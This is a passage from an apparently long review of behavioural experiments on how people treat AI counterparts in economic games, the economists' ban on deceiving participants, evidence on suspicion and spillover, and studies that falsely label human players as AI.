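The possible beneficiary made people more willing to accept low offers but did not make them offer more.

The result for accepting offers is fairly easy to interpret because the AI behaved almost identically in the two groups. Its first offer was exactly 40 points in 128 of 130 cases in one group and 125 of 130 in the other. Participants could not gain by refusing 40 points, because even if the AI then gave up all 100 points, those would be worth only 40 to them. People who refused were either punishing the AI for a lopsided offer or making a mistake, and in the last group, punishing it could also take money from another participant.

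Fu and colleagues think proposers did not respond because the advantage of moving first outweighed any concern for the beneficiary. There may be a simpler reason. In the utility model, a proposer loses a point for every extra point offered, so one who is ahead will offer more out of concern only if their β is at least one half. The average β towards a fellow human in the earlier experiment was 0.35. Most proposers were therefore probably offering just enough to avoid a refusal, and had no obvious reason to think the payment rule would change what the AI accepted. A responder gives up nothing by accepting an offer of 40, so even slight concern for the beneficiary could tip the decision.

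The responder result rests on few refusals. Participants refused 18 low offers when nobody benefited from the AI's points and 3 when somebody might benefit, and each person made several of these decisions. The difference stayed significant at the 5% level when Fu and colleagues allowed for repeated decisions by the same people. Participants in the group where somebody might benefit had only an even chance of being paid for their own points, so punishing the AI cost them less on average. If anything, this payment rule should have encouraged them to refuse more offers.

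Fu and colleagues told participants that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, but not that their concessions might raise somebody else's pay, because they did not want to hint at the behaviour they hoped to see. When asked afterwards, 24 of the 26 said they had known their concessions might do this, although 15 said it had not affected their decisions much.

### When a machine decides and a person gets the money

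People may also treat a machine differently because it makes the decision, even when they know that a person will get the money. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,905 online participants and five games. ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of a participant, who still received the resulting money. The other players knew this, and many made each decision twice, once in case the person decided and once in case ChatGPT did.

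| Behaviour towards the other side | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues estimated in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), that these reactions cost participants about 6% of their expected earnings.

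Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, which may explain part of the gaps in the first four rows. Expectations can't explain the gap in the last row because the second player has nothing left to predict, as in the trust game run by Karpus and colleagues. Participants still returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had made the trusting decision, although the money went to the same person.

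A human beneficiary does not fully remove the machine penalty. Gratitude is one plausible explanation, since someone whose AI took the risk has done less to earn a reward than someone who took the risk themselves. Participants also said afterwards that they cared less about equality when the AI decided for the other person. But people who make the same decision for a human and an AI side by side may feel that their answers should differ, which would exaggerate the gap.

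### The computer as a control condition

Many psychologists and neuroscientists have participants play against a computer to measure what is social about playing against a person. They subtract behaviour towards the computer from behaviour towards the person and attribute the difference to social motives. This works only if participants have no social motives when they play the computer, such as concern for a person who might collect its winnings.

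Houser and Kurzban's public goods design relies on this reasoning. In the studies that followed, contributions were about half as large with programs as in the ordinary game. Suppose that average contributions in the ordinary game are 1, of which a part C comes from confusion and 1 − C from social motives. If a fraction q of the social motives survives when the other players are programs, because some participants think a person gains, then contributions to the shared pot are

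C + q(1 − C)

Setting this equal to one half and solving gives C = (0.5 − q)/(1 − q). If q is zero, confusion explains half of the contributions, as the researchers concluded. If q is 0.1, it explains 44%, and if q is 0.25, it explains a third.

The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues suggests roughly how large q might be when instructions don't mention payment. Participants made generous choices 9.4% of the time when they knew nobody would benefit. The rate was 5 points higher when they had no information about this and 21 points higher when they played with a fellow human, which puts q at about a quarter. This is only an illustration, because the games were different and Houser and Kurzban's participants may have assumed something else about the programs' earnings. But the study by Yamakawa and Okano suggests the payment rule matters in public goods games too.

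Subtracting what people contribute when playing with programs from what they contribute when playing with other people can overstate kindness. In a repeated public goods game, people may contribute early on to encourage others to do the same, which is pointless if the others are programs replaying fixed choices. Some of the difference may therefore come from attempts to earn more money later.

*Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* also questions computer controls, but because participants may treat the computer like a person. In the experiment, 41 men played a prisoner's dilemma against a supposed person, a computer and a roulette. The same program played all three, but the men cooperated less with the roulette than with the other two. The researchers conclude that the men attributed human qualities to the computer, and suggest that explaining how the computer works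 would make it a better control.

The men's own ratings do not fit this very well. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the computer's capacity for feelings at 1.24, almost the same as the roulette's 1.23 and far below the supposed person's 4.12. The researchers think participants may have answered the questionnaire more rationally than they played.

The men may also have cooperated for the money. The participant moved first in each round, and after the opening rounds the program answered cooperation with cooperation 67% of the time and defection with defection 90% of the time. Mutual cooperation paid each player €2 and mutual defection paid each €1, while a lone defector got €3 and the other player got nothing. Cooperating therefore earned an average of 0.67 × 2, or €1.34, and defecting earned 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or €1.20. A selfish player who thought the computer would respond to his moves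 had a reason to cooperate with it, whether or not he thought of it as a person. It is also unclear from the main text whether anyone received the computer's winnings, so some of the men may have been cooperating to benefit a person they imagined behind it.

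## Why do economists forbid deception, and does it do the harm they fear?

In the roulette experiment, the researchers told 41 men that one of their opponents was a person, although a program chose its moves. Psychologists often use such programs, which are called pseudo-humans, but an economist who used one would have trouble publishing the result. Gneezy notes in *Experimental methods* (2026) that *Experimental Economics*, the field's flagship journal, does not consider papers that involve deception, and that most economics journals have similar policies.

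Economists defend the ban by arguing that deceiving people is wrong, that participants who suspect a trick stop responding to the payoffs in the instructions, and that deception in one study damages later studies. Researchers have tested the last two claims, and the results support the ban less clearly than most economists assume.

### Where the ban came from

In 1976 the economist Vernon Smith argued that researchers should never deceive participants, an idea he credited to the psychologist Sidney Siegel. Siegel had warned in 1964 that college students knew so much about experimental hoaxes that they might not believe an experimenter who promised to pay them.

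Gneezy quotes an account by the economist David Cooper, who asked early experimenters how the rule arose. They told him it grew gradually out of the first papers by Smith and by Charles Plott. Smith and Plott worried about losing control of their experiments, and they also wanted to set their work apart from psychology. Their readers were mostly economic theorists, who needed convincing that a laboratory could test a theory. Gneezy suggests that economists have less need to prove this today.

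### What counts as deception

Gneezy distinguishes lying from deceiving. A 58-year-old man who tells a stranger that he is closer to 40 than to 50 is lying. If he says he is closer to 50 than to 40, he is telling the truth, but the stranger may conclude that he is in his late forties.

Methodologists distinguish deception by commission, which means telling participants something false, from deception by omission, which means leaving out information in a way that may mislead them. Nobody objects to every omission, since no researcher can explain all the hypotheses and conditions in advance. The economist John Hey argued in 1998 that not telling participants something isn't deception.

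Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) note in *The Costs of Deception* that participants fill gaps in the instructions with default assumptions, for example that the other players are the people they can see in the room. A researcher who secretly replaces those people with programs has misled participants without saying anything false. Ortmann and Hertwig recommend that researchers avoid violating such assumptions, and suggest pilot sessions to find out what participants assume.

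Experiments with machines often leave room for participants to form false beliefs that the instructions never stated. Ferraz and Houf told some participants only that they faced "an opponent", and some of those opponents were AI agents. Most of the experiments that von Schenk and colleagues reviewed did not mention who received the machine's earnings.

Gneezy cites a survey of these grey areas by Gary Charness, Anya Samek and Jeroen van de Ven (2021). They e-mailed 1,554 experimental economists, of whom 788 responded, and surveyed 445 students at three universities whose economics laboratories forbid deception. Respondents rated seven practices from 1 to 7 on how deceptive each one was, and on how appropriate it would be if the research question was important and there was no other good way to answer it. The table gives the average ratings for five of the practices.

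| Practice | Deceptive: economists | Deceptive: students | Appropriate: economists | Appropriate: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using actors or scripted programs without telling participants | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Relying on participants to misread the instructions | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Adding more rounds after announcing the last one | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Not telling people that they are in an experiment | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
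| Promising random partners but drawing them from a subgroup | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

Economists objected most to the scripted actors and programs, the practice closest to using a pseudo-human. Students found it much less troubling, and the table probably understates the difference because only the students' version of the question stated that participants were led to believe they were dealing with another participant like themselves. Students were more bothered than economists by experiments on people who don't know they are taking part.

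Economists also disagreed with one another. When the survey asked whether it is unethical to deceive participants, 20% chose the top of the scale and 6% chose the bottom. Charness and colleagues conclude that a blanket ban on grey-area practices may be too strict. They also want journals to specify which practices they count as deception, because authors currently depend on the opinions of whichever referees they get.

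### Is deceiving participants wrong in itself?

Smith wrote in 2017 that his real reason for the rule was that deception is immoral. Gneezy distinguishes a narrow version of this argument, that researchers must pay participants what they promise, from a broad version, that lying is wrong whatever happens to the money. Suppose a researcher promises participants $10 if a coin lands heads, then skips the toss and tells everyone it landed heads. Nobody has lost anything, so this is wrong only under the broad version.

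In games with a second player, even the narrow version should rule out some lies that don't affect participants' own pay. A dictator who gives 3 units to a receiver who doesn't exist takes home what the instructions promised, but has given up money that nobody received.

Another objection is that people who receive incomplete or misleading information cannot give fully informed consent, as Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* points out. Some might have declined to take part if they had known the truth.

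Economists do not apply the ethical argument consistently. In audit studies, which test for discrimination, researchers send people to pose as car buyers or job applicants, and economists publish the results. The researchers deceive the car dealers and take up time that could have gone to real customers. Gneezy infers that economists' real reasons for the ban must be practical. But the inconsistency doesn't refute the ethical argument, since audit studies may be unethical too, or may be justified because discrimination is so hard to detect in any other way.

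Many participants seem fairly tolerant of deception. In the survey by Charness and colleagues, students rated how unethical it is at 2.8 out of 7 on average, while economists rated it at 4.7. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, asked 1,209 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, whether researchers there should be allowed to misstate the purpose of a study. About 78% said yes. When paid to guess accurately how many other workers would agree, they guessed 54% on average. Some workers may have been more critical than they admitted, or they may have misjudged their peers.

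There is also some evidence that mild deception does little emotional harm. *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* reports an experiment in which false instructions and false feedback did not damage participants' mood or their trust in researchers, but unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter did. These findings do not answer the objection about consent, because people can forgive a lie that they would have wanted to know about beforehand.

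### The conditions psychologists set

Psychologists give two main reasons for deceiving participants. People may behave differently if they know what a study is about, especially when it concerns something embarrassing such as obedience or conformity. Deception also lets researchers create situations that would rarely arise naturally. In the two studies in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, researchers told 212 students they were interacting with other people over a network, but a script simulated every partner. The researchers defend this as a minor deception that let them show each student every combination of partner reputation and behaviour that their theories required.

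The use of deception spread quickly after the Second World War. Ortmann and Hertwig cite counts showing that the share of studies using deception in a leading social psychology journal rose from 9% in 1948 to 69% in 1975, and was between 31% and 47% in the 1990s. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Barrett, Neuberg and Luce examined 1,130 studies published in the same journal, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, between 2000 and 2022 and found some form of deception in 75%. The counts are based on different definitions of deception, so they do not show that its use has doubled since the 1990s.

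Some early studies were brutal. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a 1964 study in which volunteers with alcoholism thought they were testing a possible treatment. The researchers injected them with a drug that briefly paralysed their breathing, and many believed they were dying. Public concern about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants thought they were giving another person electric shocks, did more than anything else to make psychologists write rules for themselves.

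The current rules of the American Psychological Association (APA) allow deception under three conditions:

- The study's scientific, educational or applied value justifies it, and no effective non-deceptive alternative is feasible.
- Researchers explain the deception to participants as early as they can, preferably straight after participation and no later than the end of data collection.
- Participants may then withdraw their data.

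The 2017 version of the APA's ethics code contains these conditions, and its replacement has been slow to appear. A draft was open for public comment until 19 March 2025, according to the International Association of Applied Psychology. In August 2025 the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that the task force was still reviewing the responses and planned to release another draft for comment. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for the August 2026 convention, still listed a session on the current draft.

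Researchers often seem to ignore the condition about alternatives. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* draws on a meta-analysis, led by Thielmann, of 770 studies of generosity and cooperation. In 266 of them (35%), researchers told participants something false, and many of those studies could have used a non-deceptive method. Ortmann and Hertwig describe a public goods experiment that a defender of deception had cited as impossible to do honestly. The economist Nicholas Bardsley then repeated it without deceiving anyone. Ortmann and Hertwig fear that if economists accepted deception, they would have less reason to invent such methods.

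A few economists would accept rules much like the APA's. Cooper proposed in 2014 that deception might be permissible if it does participants no unusual harm, the study would be prohibitively difficult without it, researchers debrief everyone properly, and the results are valuable enough to outweigh the drawbacks.

### Do doubting participants stop responding to the payoffs?

Economists pay participants so that their choices have known consequences. If a participant doubts the stated consequences, the researcher no longer knows what the person is choosing between. In a dictator game, for example, a participant who isn't sure that the receiver exists has less reason to give. The same is true of a participant who is paired with a machine and doubts that anyone collects its winnings. The researcher would then underestimate how much these participants care about others.

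A study without deception can create the same doubt. Some dictator games are so anonymous that not even the experimenter knows who gave what. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Moore (2001), as described by Gneezy, found that this anonymity led some dictators to wonder whether there was a receiver at all, and that the doubt affected their behaviour.

Ortmann and Hertwig looked for evidence in psychology, where deception was common enough to study. The largest group of studies concerned conformity. In a typical experiment, actors posing as participants give an obviously wrong answer, for example about which of several lines is longest, and researchers record how often the real participant agrees. Until the mid-1960s, about 10% of participants in these experiments reported being suspicious. Between 1967 and 1973, after deception had become widespread, 40% to 60% did. Ortmann and Hertwig found 14 studies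 that compared suspicious and unsuspicious participants. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten studies and about the same in the other four.

That comparison is weak because people who distrust experimenters may also be less inclined to go along with a group. Experiments that deliberately make some participants suspicious avoid this problem, and Ortmann and Hertwig found eight. Participants usually changed their behaviour when they learned the study's true purpose or were told they would definitely be deceived. A general warning that deception might happen mostly made no difference. One of the researchers, P. D. Finney, suggested that participants already expected possible deception, so they learned nothing new from the warning.

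Rahwan and colleagues provoked suspicion in online experiments. In one, 927 workers flipped a coin ten times at home and earned 5 cents for every win they reported. In another, 1,209 workers rolled a die and earned up to 50 cents depending on the number they reported. Nobody could check the results, so workers could cheat. Workers read either the true purpose of the study, a vague description, or a false one. In the die experiment, a further group read that the study was about "Juggling Clowns", which was meant to sound absurd. That group was more suspicious than the others but did not cheat more or less than they did.

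Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) also found no effect of suspicion on how people played, in a study described by the Psychonomic Society. More than 600 people from psychology, economics and online participant pools played games including the dictator and ultimatum games, without deception, and then answered questions about whether they had suspected any. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, favoured no effect over an effect by more than 30 to 1.

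Suspicion may change behaviour only when it removes a reason for acting, which would reconcile these results. A worker who reports a die roll earns the same bonus whether or not the researchers have lied about the study's purpose. But a person who thinks the rest of the group are actors has no group to conform to, and a player in a dictator game who thinks there is no receiver has nobody to be generous to. Rahwan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 565 honesty experiments that fits this explanation. Deception made no difference in coin and die tasks, but it was associated with less dishonesty in games where one player sends another a possibly false message. In those games, researchers had deceived participants about the other player's role.

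The dictator game results of Krasnow and colleagues fit the explanation less well. But their participants were not randomly assigned to be suspicious, and someone who vaguely suspects deception may still believe the receiver is real.

Many participants also hide their suspicions. Ortmann and Hertwig describe experiments in which an accomplice of the researchers told participants about the study beforehand. When the experimenter later asked whether they had known anything, between 30% and 80% lied, depending on the condition. *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research* (Blackhart, Brown and colleagues, 2012) also found that participants were often unwilling to admit suspicion, although a reward and a computerised questionnaire helped a little.

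When participants hide their suspicion, researchers underestimate its effect. Suppose 40 out of 100 dictators doubt that the receiver exists and give 1 unit each, while the other 60 give 3 each. If only half the doubters admit their doubts, researchers will compare those 20, who gave 1 unit each, with the 80 they count as trusting, who gave an average of 2.5. They will find a gap of 1.5 units when the true gap is 2.

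This comparison requires a suspicion check, a question asking whether participants doubted what they were told. Barrett and colleagues found that only 12% of the studies they examined reported using one.

### Does deception in one study spoil the next?

Gneezy considers damage to later studies the strongest argument for the ban. He quotes Tim Cason, a former editor of *Experimental Economics*, who half-jokingly told people who asked about deception that the journal might publish one paper that used it, but would then reject every later paper from the same laboratory.

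Economists worry that deception creates the same problem as a public goods game. Participants' trust is useful to every researcher who recruits from the same pool. A researcher who deceives them gets all the benefit of the deception but bears only a small part of the harm, because other researchers run most of the later studies.

In *To deceive or not to deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested whether deceiving people in one study changes how they behave in later ones, an effect called a subject-pool spillover. They recruited 261 people, mostly students, at the University of California, Berkeley, for a repeated trust game in which senders received $20 a round. In five of the ten sessions, 132 participants played with one another. In the other five, 129 participants thought they were doing the same, but each played with a program that imitated the human players from earlier sessions.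 The two groups played similarly. Senders sent an average of $13.33 to people and $14.59 to the program, which was not a significant difference, and receivers returned about 41% in both groups.

While participants waited for their cheques, the researchers told the second group that their partners had been programs. Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everybody to a new study, with a $10 bonus for coming. The 142 people who returned played a dictator game with $20 and a prisoner's dilemma, and made ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. Jamison and colleagues expected deceived participants to suspect that their new partners were also programs, and so to give and cooperate less.

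| | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned for the second study | 58% | 51% |
| Women who returned | 66% | 43% |
| Men who returned | 48% | 65% |
| Kept in the dictator game | $14.58 | $14.92 |
| Defected in the prisoner's dilemma | 65% | 68% |
| Chose inconsistently between gambles | 3% | 14% |

Overall, deceived participants were not significantly less likely to return, and they played the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma about the same as the others. They were less consistent in choosing between gambles. The odds of the large prize rose from one choice to the next, so a person with consistent tastes would switch from the safer gamble to the riskier one at most once. Nine of the 65 deceived participants switched back and forth, compared with 2 of the 77 others. Jamison and colleagues suggest that the deceived group took the task less seriously.

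Some of the many comparisons would look significant by chance. After a correction for this, only one difference in return rates remained significant: deceived women came back less often. The theory didn't predict that men would do the opposite, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The difference in inconsistent choices remained significant only among women, and only at the 10% level.

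The study could also have missed moderate effects. Judging by its standard errors, deception may have changed the overall return rate by anything from a 19-point drop to a 5-point rise. The dictator game result is more precise. Deceived participants may have kept anywhere from $1 less to about $1.70 more than the others, so a large effect on generosity is unlikely. But almost half of the original participants did not return, and if deception drove away the people it would have affected most, those who came back would look unaffected.

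Jamison and colleagues remark that psychologists and economists each thought the study's results confirmed what they already believed. Gneezy writes that significantly fewer of its participants returned after being deceived, but the difference was significant only among women.

Barrera and Simpson (2012), in *Much Ado About Deception*, ran a similar study in a social psychology laboratory. Deception changed participants' beliefs about researchers' use of deception, but not how they behaved in later experiments. Rahwan and colleagues cite a replication of the Berkeley study, apparently this one, that lost only 8% of its participants between the two phases, which makes it much harder to argue that the people affected by the deception had stayed away.

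Ortmann and Hertwig had reached a more worrying conclusion from older studies. In one experiment, researchers gave students false feedback on a reading task and then told only some of them that it was false. Those who were told expected to be more suspicious in future research, although they did not rate psychologists as less honest in general. In a survey of 255 psychology students, being deceived once was enough to make students expect more deception. Deceived participants sometimes, but not always, behaved differently in later experiments, and did so more often when the new experiment resembled the old one. Many studies that pair people with machines use the same few games, so someone who has learned that their partner in one prisoner's dilemma was secretly a program has good reason to wonder about the next partner.

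These studies also reveal a problem with the APA's conditions for deception. Researchers must debrief the participants they deceive, but debriefing teaches participants that researchers lie. Participants who never found out would have little reason to distrust the next study.

Participants may also become suspicious because of what they hear from friends or learn in lectures. Ortmann and Hertwig call this indirect experience and found no clear evidence that it matters, but they suggest that psychologists may have adapted to avoid the problem. More than 93% of American psychology departments with participant pools recruited from introductory courses, whose students have had little time to learn about famous deceptions. They also describe an experiment in which a participant had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the five others present said they had thought the experimenter might have staged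 it, and one of them had studied psychology at school.

Ortmann and Hertwig conclude that economists should keep the ban on deception, but newer evidence makes the danger look smaller. Krasnow and colleagues found that participants who said researchers had deceived them before were no more suspicious than the rest. Rahwan and colleagues found more suspicion among previously deceived workers, but no difference in honesty. The deceived workers were also 13 percentage points more likely to remember the study's stated purpose correctly, so past deception may make people read more carefully.

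None of this is a direct test of the case that matters most for experiments with machines. Such a test would deceive some people about whether their counterpart was human, keep nearly all of them for a second study, and measure whether they believed its description of their counterpart. Barrera and Simpson come closest, but they found a change in beliefs about deception. Such beliefs could distort a comparison between a human and an AI even if average behaviour barely changed, because people might doubt the description "a person" but accept "an AI".

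### Participants who leave before the debriefing

Laboratory participants usually stay to collect their money and hear an explanation of the study, but online participants can close the browser halfway through and may never learn that the study involved a lie or that they could withdraw their data.

*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* reports how researchers handled this. Of the 157 online studies in the meta-analysis, 42 published ones had deceived participants. Only 14 of the 42 mentioned a debriefing, generally at the end of the task or survey, and none described a way to reach people who had left early. When the reviewers wrote to the original researchers, 56% replied, and all who replied confirmed that they had not debriefed participants who dropped out. Such studies did not meet the APA's conditions, even if the deception itself was justified.

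Researchers could put a button to the debriefing on every page, but many people would close the window instead. A script could show the debriefing when they do, but some browsers block such scripts. The reviewers prefer to collect e-mail addresses and store them separately from the data. Each person then receives one link to the study and another to withdraw, so researchers can debrief everyone who started. Recruitment websites sometimes forbid collecting addresses, but researchers can usually contact participants through the site.

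The two sets of concerns conflict here, because better debriefing would bring online studies into line with the ethics code but would also tell more panel members that researchers had lied to them.

### Should the rules be looser online?

Economists designed their ban on deception for university laboratories that could build a reputation for honesty. Even there, the reputation may be weaker than economists hope. Only 27% of the students Charness and colleagues surveyed knew that their economics laboratory had a rule against deception.

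Online panels make such a reputation harder to build. Economists and psychologists recruit from the same websites, and participants often cannot tell who is running a study or which rules apply. Rahwan and colleagues surveyed 1,209 workers, and only 11% said that researchers had never deceived them.

Gneezy therefore proposes a "split-personality" approach. Physical economics laboratories would keep the strict ban and run the experiments that need the most control, including games that measure social preferences. Online, economists would follow a looser rule that prohibits outright falsehoods but tolerates some misleading omissions. Researchers would weigh each omission's benefits against its drawbacks, and would use online samples mainly for games in which control over social preferences matters less, such as coordination games. Since online participants already expect looser standards,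 Gneezy sees little point in demanding more of economists than of everyone else.

Some evidence supports the proposal. Suspicion had little effect on behaviour in the online studies by Rahwan and colleagues, and Krasnow and colleagues found that people from online pools were the least likely to express suspicion when asked. If panel members already know that studies may deceive them and still behave normally, stricter rules for economists would achieve little.

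A rule that only economists follow cannot protect their studies from lies told by others. Suppose that, among the studies on a panel that promise a human partner, economists run 30% and always tell the truth, while psychologists run 70% and lie in 40% of theirs. Then 28% of the promises are false. Participants who know this rate but cannot tell the studies apart should give every promise, including economists', a 72% chance of being true. If economists also lied 40% of the time, that chance would fall to 60%. Economists' honesty therefore raises confidence in every promise by 12 percentage points, and most of that benefit goes to psychologists because they run most of the studies. To gain the full benefit themselves, economists would have to make their studies recognisable.

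Gneezy mentions a suggestion, which he credits to van de Ven, that researchers create an online platform with the strict rules of an economics laboratory and make sure all its participants know them. Participants could then trust any promise that their partner was human. Somebody would have to run the platform and exclude researchers who broke the rules.

The looser rule is a poor fit for research on how people treat machines. Gneezy would keep dictator games, trust games and social dilemmas in physical laboratories, yet von Schenk, Dvorak, Ferraz and their colleagues ran theirs online with more than a thousand people each. The omissions he would tolerate could also do more damage in these studies than elsewhere. A researcher who says "another player" and supplies a program has not lied, but participants who later find out may stop assuming that "another player" means a person.

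## What is gained and lost by misinforming participants about whom they face?

Researchers who tell participants something false about a counterpart usually want to change its description while keeping everything else the same. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, gives examples from human-computer interaction, a field that has no rule against deception. Together with the studies of games, they cover five kinds of false statement:

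- A program presented as a person. In the prisoner's dilemma run by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 160 people played against a learning program that the researchers had described as human.
- A person presented as an AI, known as a Wizard-of-Oz design. Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had human workers play the part of chatbots, and told participants that these imitated a toddler, a recent graduate or a trained professional, among others.
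- A hand-written script presented as an AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to make the meal low in carbohydrates. The "AI" that advised them was a simulation, which the researchers had set to recognise the right ingredient 75% of the time.
- Real output with the wrong author. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) told participants that a response came from a person or from an AI, regardless of who or what had written it.
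- A misleading accuracy figure. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate. Its true accuracy was 70.8% on the full training data, and only 58.3% of the predictions that participants saw in the main task were correct.

Misinforming participants can fail in different ways. Buçinca and colleagues used a script to control how often the AI erred and what errors it made, but participants may have doubted that any AI was involved. When researchers give real text the wrong author, its style may reveal the true one.

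The accuracy figure causes a problem even if everyone believes it. Rastogi and colleagues wanted to study anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to a first suggestion, and picked practice examples on which the model really was 85% accurate. But someone who is right 70% of the time alone should follow an adviser who is right 85% of the time. Collins objects that the researchers had given participants good reason to trust the model, so following it was not clearly a bias. Rastogi and colleagues reply that real users also meet models that do worse in use than in testing. That is true, but those users are misinformed rather than biased.

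Collins thinks scripts are harder to justify now that language models make it easy to build a working AI for an experiment. But a real model is harder to control, and control is the main reason to present a person as an AI in a bargaining game.

### A bargaining game in which every "AI" was a person

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, by Tahmineh Godazgar, Nico Mutzner and Taha Yasseri, shows what false labels can achieve. The researchers analysed 2,234 US participants, recruited through Prolific and put into groups of three. Each group had 12 points to divide and played ten rounds with the same members.

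Players proposed a division by clicking on a grid. A deal became final once at least two of the three had held the same division for ten seconds, so two players could agree to leave the third with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. The researchers paid each participant for one randomly chosen round.

The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", though every player was a person. Players didn't know their own labels. Some groups had three players with the same label, and others had a mix. The table shows the results for the mixed groups.

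| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Share of rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | 99.6p | 87.3p |
| Average first offer from a "human" facing one opponent of each label | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |

Players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Most of the gap (71%) came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and the rest came from being left out more often. Even when all three players accepted a deal, those labelled as AI received about 12 pence less.

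The gap was 22 pence when the other two players both appeared as human and 12 pence when only one did. It did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

The researchers also varied how they described the AI. Half of the groups read that some players might be AI agents trained on human play, and the other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. The gap was 16.0 pence with the agent wording and 14.8 pence with the delegate wording.

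That is weak evidence that the wording makes no difference. The confidence interval runs from a gap about 8 pence smaller under the delegate wording to a gap about 7 pence larger, so delegation could have halved the penalty. Godazgar and colleagues also tested whether any difference was smaller than 7 pence, the smallest difference they considered important, and narrowly failed to show that it was (p = 0.051).

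In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, by contrast, naming a human beneficiary removed about three-fifths of the penalty. Participants there chose between fixed divisions, whereas these players competed for the same 12 points and had to guess what an opponent would accept. Fu and colleagues likewise found that a possible beneficiary did not make people offer more.

### What the false labels bought

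Godazgar and colleagues assigned labels without regard to who the players were, and no player knew their own label. People labelled AI therefore had no reason to be slower, stingier or more predictable than anyone else. This is an advantage over studies with working agents, such as Ferraz and Houf's, in which the agents took longer to bid than people did.

The play came from the same source under every label, but the moves themselves could differ. Someone who keeps receiving low offers will start to bargain differently, and that reaction becomes part of the measured effect. Players with different labels also faced different opponents. In a group with one "AI" and two "humans", the "AI" saw two humans while each of the others saw one human and one AI. Even when the comparison was limited to players who faced the same combination of opponents, gaps of 10 to 15 pence remained.

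The experiment cannot show how people would treat a real AI, which might make offers that no person would make. In the negotiation study by Fu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 opened with exactly 40 points almost every time. People might come to value that consistency, or learn to exploit it. The lack of change over ten rounds is also hard to generalise, because the "AIs" were people, so their opponents gained no experience of how an AI bargains.

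The description may have made the deception easier to believe, since people would expect an agent trained on human play to make human-like moves. But participants were therefore reacting to the idea of an AI that behaves like a person, and they might treat other kinds of AI differently.

The labels also affected people's pay. Godazgar and colleagues state that they did not deceive participants about the payment rule or the consequences of their own choices. This is true of each participant's own bonus, but a player who offered "an AI agent" 2 points instead of 3 was withholding a point from a person, and might have acted differently had they known. In mixed groups, people with the AI label earned about 15 pence less on average than those with the human label. The sum is small, and the researchers explained at the end that every player was human, but participants had not agreed to bear this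 cost.

### How disbelief shrinks a measured effect

A label can have its full effect only on people who believe it. Let t be the true gap between how much a counterpart earns when others are sure it is a person and how much it earns when they are sure it is an AI. Suppose a share d of the players who see the "AI" label think they are facing a person, and a share e of those who see the "Human" label think they are facing an AI.

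Assume also that players act on what they believe, that doubters are otherwise like everyone else, and that the effects simply average out. A counterpart labelled AI then loses (1 − d)t on average, and one labelled human loses et. The measured gap is the difference:

(1 − d)t − et = (1 − d − e)t

The true gap is therefore the measured gap divided by 1 − d − e. The table shows this calculation for the measured gap of 15.4 pence.

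| | Nobody doubts "Human" | 20% doubt "Human" | 40% doubt "Human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody doubts "AI" | 15p | 19p | 26p |
| 12% doubt "AI" | 17p | 23p | 32p |
| 30% doubt "AI" | 22p | 31p | 51p |

Godazgar and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they had doubted that the opponents shown as AI were AI systems, and 204 of 2,227 (9.2%) said yes. But only about 1,690 participants had faced an opponent labelled as AI. If all the doubters were among them, the share is 12%, and correcting for that alone would put the true gap at about 17 pence instead of 15. Some participants may not have reported their doubts.

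The question covered only the AI label, so it can't be used to estimate e. Doubts about the human label could matter more, since online participants know bots exist and may wonder whether a supposed person is one. Measuring what participants believed is a separate problem.

Disbelief also makes an effect harder to detect. If 12% doubt one label and 20% doubt the other, the measured effect is 68% of the true one, and a study needs about 2.2 times as many participants to have the same chance of finding it.

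All this assumes that doubters treat a supposed AI as they would treat a person. Suppose instead that the 12% who doubt resent the trick and each cost their counterpart 30 pence. The gap among believers would then be (15.4 − 0.12 × 30)/0.88, or about 13 pence, so the experiment would have overstated the penalty.

### When hiding the machine is the point of the experiment

Deception is easiest to defend when researchers want to know what concealment itself does. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested whether a bot gets less cooperation when it discloses that it is a bot. The bot got more cooperation than real people did while its identity was hidden, but disclosure reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points and eliminated the advantage.

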